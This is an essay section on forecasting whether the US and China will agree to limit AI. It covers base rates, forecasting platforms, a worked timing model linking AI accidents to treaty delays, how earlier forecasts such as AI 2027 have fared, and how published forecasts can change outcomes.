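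The same people predicted that three leading AI companies would have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern even though they underestimated how fast the business would grow. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, so they may have expected other people to start sharing their worry. This is only one question in one year, but it is a reason not to assume that concern rises along with AI's success.

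### Base rates and chains of steps

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. The United States and China have never had a treaty limiting AI. Under a rule from the mathematician Laplace, after n years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2). That chance is 1 in 6, or 17%, if we count from ChatGPT's release four years ago, but 1 in 72, or 1.4%, if we count from 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI. The rule doesn't settle which starting year is right. Base rates from past disasters similarly depend on which disasters we count, and people remember the ones that led to treaties.

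Splitting a forecast into conditional steps makes disagreements easier to find, as it did for Larsen and Lifland. It also tends to make the overall probability too low, because people list the steps on one route to an agreement and forget the other routes.

A vivid story makes it easy to overlook how much depends on a single assumption. In 2023 Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, held a workshop with the Future of Life Institute at which about 20 people combined scenarios with forecasts. One group described, without predicting it, how the world might come to pause AI by 2030. In this scenario, terrorists use AI in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, the coverage brings governments together, and China accepts a treaty in exchange for access to computing power. The group assumed that China would still be at least five years behind. DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best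 American models less than two years after the workshop, which made that bargain much less plausible.

The workshop defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that leads a head of state or senior minister of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. This definition is easy to score, but forecasters can't use it to predict whether disasters will cause concern, because a disaster that caused none wouldn't count.

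It may help to ask experts which events would change their minds, and then forecast those events. Researchers who interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters this way produced questions about 2030 that were, on average, nine times as informative about extinction risk as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The exact ratio is uncertain because it relies on estimates from only eight superforecasters.

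### Panels and platforms

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting methods, finds strong evidence that some of them work, and that they have even beaten trained intelligence analysts. It also calls much of the research immature. The best-known tests used questions that resolved within about a year, so they are weak evidence about forecasts for 2035.

Expert panels can explain their reasoning, but they can be slow to see how fast AI is changing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. AI experts may also know little about how the US Senate approves treaties.

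Readers can misunderstand what question experts were answering. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that one question had asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario of AI progress. Someone could be sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario without thinking it has a 30% chance of happening.

Forecasting platforms update faster than surveys, but small changes in a question's wording can change their forecasts a lot. In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 20% chance that the United States and China would be "party to" a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development by 2030. That December, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that both countries would have "signed" one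 by 2030. For 2040, the forecasts were 37% and 70%, respectively.

A country that signs a treaty usually isn't bound until it ratifies. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. That could explain part of the gap, and different people may also have answered the two questions.

Some market prices contain almost no information. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* showed a 25% chance of a joint commitment by the end of 2027, but that was only the starting price, before anyone had traded.

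### A timing calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented except the delays, which come from past agreements. Suppose serious AI accidents happen at random at a rate of r = 0.3 a year. Suppose also that an agreement must come within D = 4 years to be useful, perhaps because AGI arrives then. If states need L years after an accident to agree, the accident must happen in the first D − L years. The chance of at least one that early is

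P = 1 − exp(−r(D − L)),

or zero if L is greater than D.

The chance is about 66% if the delay is five months, as it was for the Chernobyl conventions. It falls to about 39% with the Montreal Protocol's 28 months, and to zero with the pandemic agreement's 64 months.

An early accident may still not lead to any agreement. If the chance that it does is q = 20%, the totals fall to 13%, 8% and zero. These figures assume the world gets only one chance at an agreement. If every accident instead has its own 20% chance of leading to one, the first two totals are 19% and 10%.

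The next table starts from the single-try case with a 28-month delay, which gives 8%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Less favourable value | Total | More favourable value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents a year, r | 0.04 | 1% | 1 | 16% |
| Delay, L | 64 months | 0% | 5 months | 13% |
| Deadline, D | 2 years | 0% | 8 years | 16% |
| Chance of agreement, q | 2% | 1% | 50% | 20% |

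If the delay is longer than the time left, the other inputs don't matter. Otherwise the chance of agreement, q, matters most, because the total can't exceed it. With q at 20%, the total would be only 20% even if an accident were certain to happen tomorrow. We also know less about q than about any other input.

The low value for r comes from the institute's survey. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in one event by the end of 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these give about a 16% chance by 2031, or 0.03 to 0.04 events a year. Smaller incidents, like those of 2026, may well happen every year, but each is less likely to lead to a strict agreement, so a forecaster who counts them should raise r and lower q.

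The formula also assumes a constant accident rate. If accidents become more common as AI improves, a larger share of them will come too late. Suppose the rate rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 a year over the four years, so that the average is still 0.3. With a 28-month delay, the chance of an early enough accident drops from 39% to 26%.

The forecast needs different inputs for different agreements. An incident channel might have q = 60% and a delay of five months, for a total of 40%. A halt to AI development might have q = 5% and a delay of 28 months, for a total of 2%.

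### How earlier forecasts did

Matthew Barnett's 2023 forecast that society would give AI something close to the attention it deserves is too vague to score, because people disagree about how much it deserves. He also expected rules to become stricter as AI became more powerful. They did in the EU and California, but the US government dropped Biden's reporting requirements in 2025, while AI was improving quickly.

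Barnett's most specific forecast, a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would require sensible tests for deception before 2035, is still open. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the tests become law, 60% scores 0.16 and 90% scores 0.01. If they don't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.81. A range that wide lets a forecaster choose the better number afterwards. But Barnett also wrote a Manifold question listing the kinds of test that would count, which makes his forecast much easier to judge than most.

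The commenter who predicted in 2024 that the parties would divide over AI also thought that 10 to 50% of the public could want to ban it at any cost. Testing that forecast would require a poll on banning AI at any cost, and the range is so wide that most results would fall within it.

The autumn polls partly supported the commenter's prediction about the parties. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a survey from early 2026 that gave it less support. About two thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, with almost no difference between the parties.

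The commenter correctly thought a backlash was likely. Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* (2026) describes booed graduation speeches and Molotov cocktails thrown at executives' homes. It also cites Data Center Watch's count of 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025. But people were mostly angry about jobs, children and electricity, so a forecast of a backlash against the danger of AGI would have been less accurate. The "little data" essay, where the comment appeared, gave no date or probability for a shift in opinion, so it can't be shown to be wrong yet.

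*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, is harder to grade because the predicted dates for most of its political events haven't arrived. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. It did not grade public or government reactions.

In the scenario summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the US government "wakes up" in early 2027, perhaps after seeing what AI could do in cyberwarfare, and brings AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors. China wakes up at about the same time and steals the leading American model. Both countries then race to advance AI despite public objections.

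"Wakes up" is too vague to score. The June order and the September dialogue could both count, which would mean the government woke up early, but someone who thinks waking up means accepting limits on AI could say it hasn't happened yet. The theft and the contractor relationship are much easier to check, and the deadline for both is close. The scenario's guess that cyberattacks would get the government's attention already looks right.

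Short-term treaty questions have been easier to forecast. Eleven people on Metaculus put the chance of a US-China AI treaty at 1%, and the question resolved no. Such correct forecasts are weak evidence of skill, because anyone who always predicts no treaty will be right until the first one is signed.

### Current forecasts

| Event | Source and date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | Metaculus, June 2026 | 9% |
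| US and China "party to" a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development | Metaculus, July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| International moratorium on frontier AGI by the end of 2033 | Manifold, March 2026 | 23% |
| "US government control of any US AI company or project before 2029?" | Metaculus, June 2026 | 23% |
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026, median expert | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |
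| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |

These forecasts suggest that a government is much more likely to restrict a company at home than to agree on limits with a rival. They also suggest that a serious accident is more likely than a strict treaty, although the deadlines differ too much for a direct comparison. The Manifold figure deserves the least weight because few people traded on it. A moratorium that a US-led coalition forced on others would also meet the market's criteria, though it would be different from an agreement between rivals.

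All of these forecasts predate the July break-ins, so they need updating. Suppose that what has happened since, including the incident channel and the failure to agree on anything stricter, was twice as likely if the US and China are heading for a limit as if they aren't. The 9% forecast would then rise to about 17%. Someone who thinks those events were equally likely either way should stay at 9%.

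Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, makes the bolder forecast in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. The forecast has a date but no agreed measure, and the midterm polls showed how much the results depend on the question asked. A fair test would make voters choose one issue, and AI would need to gain a great deal in two years to come first.

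### Forecasts that change what happens

A political forecast can change the outcome it predicts by affecting whether people try to bring it about. Suppose a treaty has a 15% chance if somebody drafts it in advance and a 5% chance if nobody does. If experts announce 5%, campaigners may decide that drafting is a waste of time, which would make the forecast correct. If experts announce 15%, campaigners may write the draft, and that forecast would be correct instead. Either forecast could be accurate, but announcing the lower one would do harm by reducing the chance of a treaty.

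A forecast of alarm can lead people to put off preparing until the alarm comes. The 66% chance in the timing example depends on a delay of only five months, which the Chernobyl negotiators managed because they already had guidelines to edit. If campaigners rely on that figure and put off drafting until the accident, the delay could grow to 28 months, and the chance would fall to 39%.

A forecast can also cause the wrong kind of alarm. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, hoped it would help everyone prepare. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that many readers took the forecast as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. If officials read it that way, its story of a reckless race could encourage them to race. Vice President JD Vance indicated in an interview that he had read the forecast, but the interview can't show whether it affected any decision,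 and American officials already had plenty of reasons to worry about China.

Forecasts of catastrophe have a related problem, because they often include a guess about how people will respond. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. In the earlier study of AI sceptics and more worried forecasters, six of the worried group lowered their estimates of the danger, and three of those six said this was partly because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention after GPT-4. The lower estimates depend partly on that attention, so a minister who relaxed because of them would be removing part of their basis.

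Forecasters can avoid some of this by publishing both numbers, such as 5% without a draft and 15% with one. Readers can then see what their effort might change, and acting on the forecast doesn't make it wrong.
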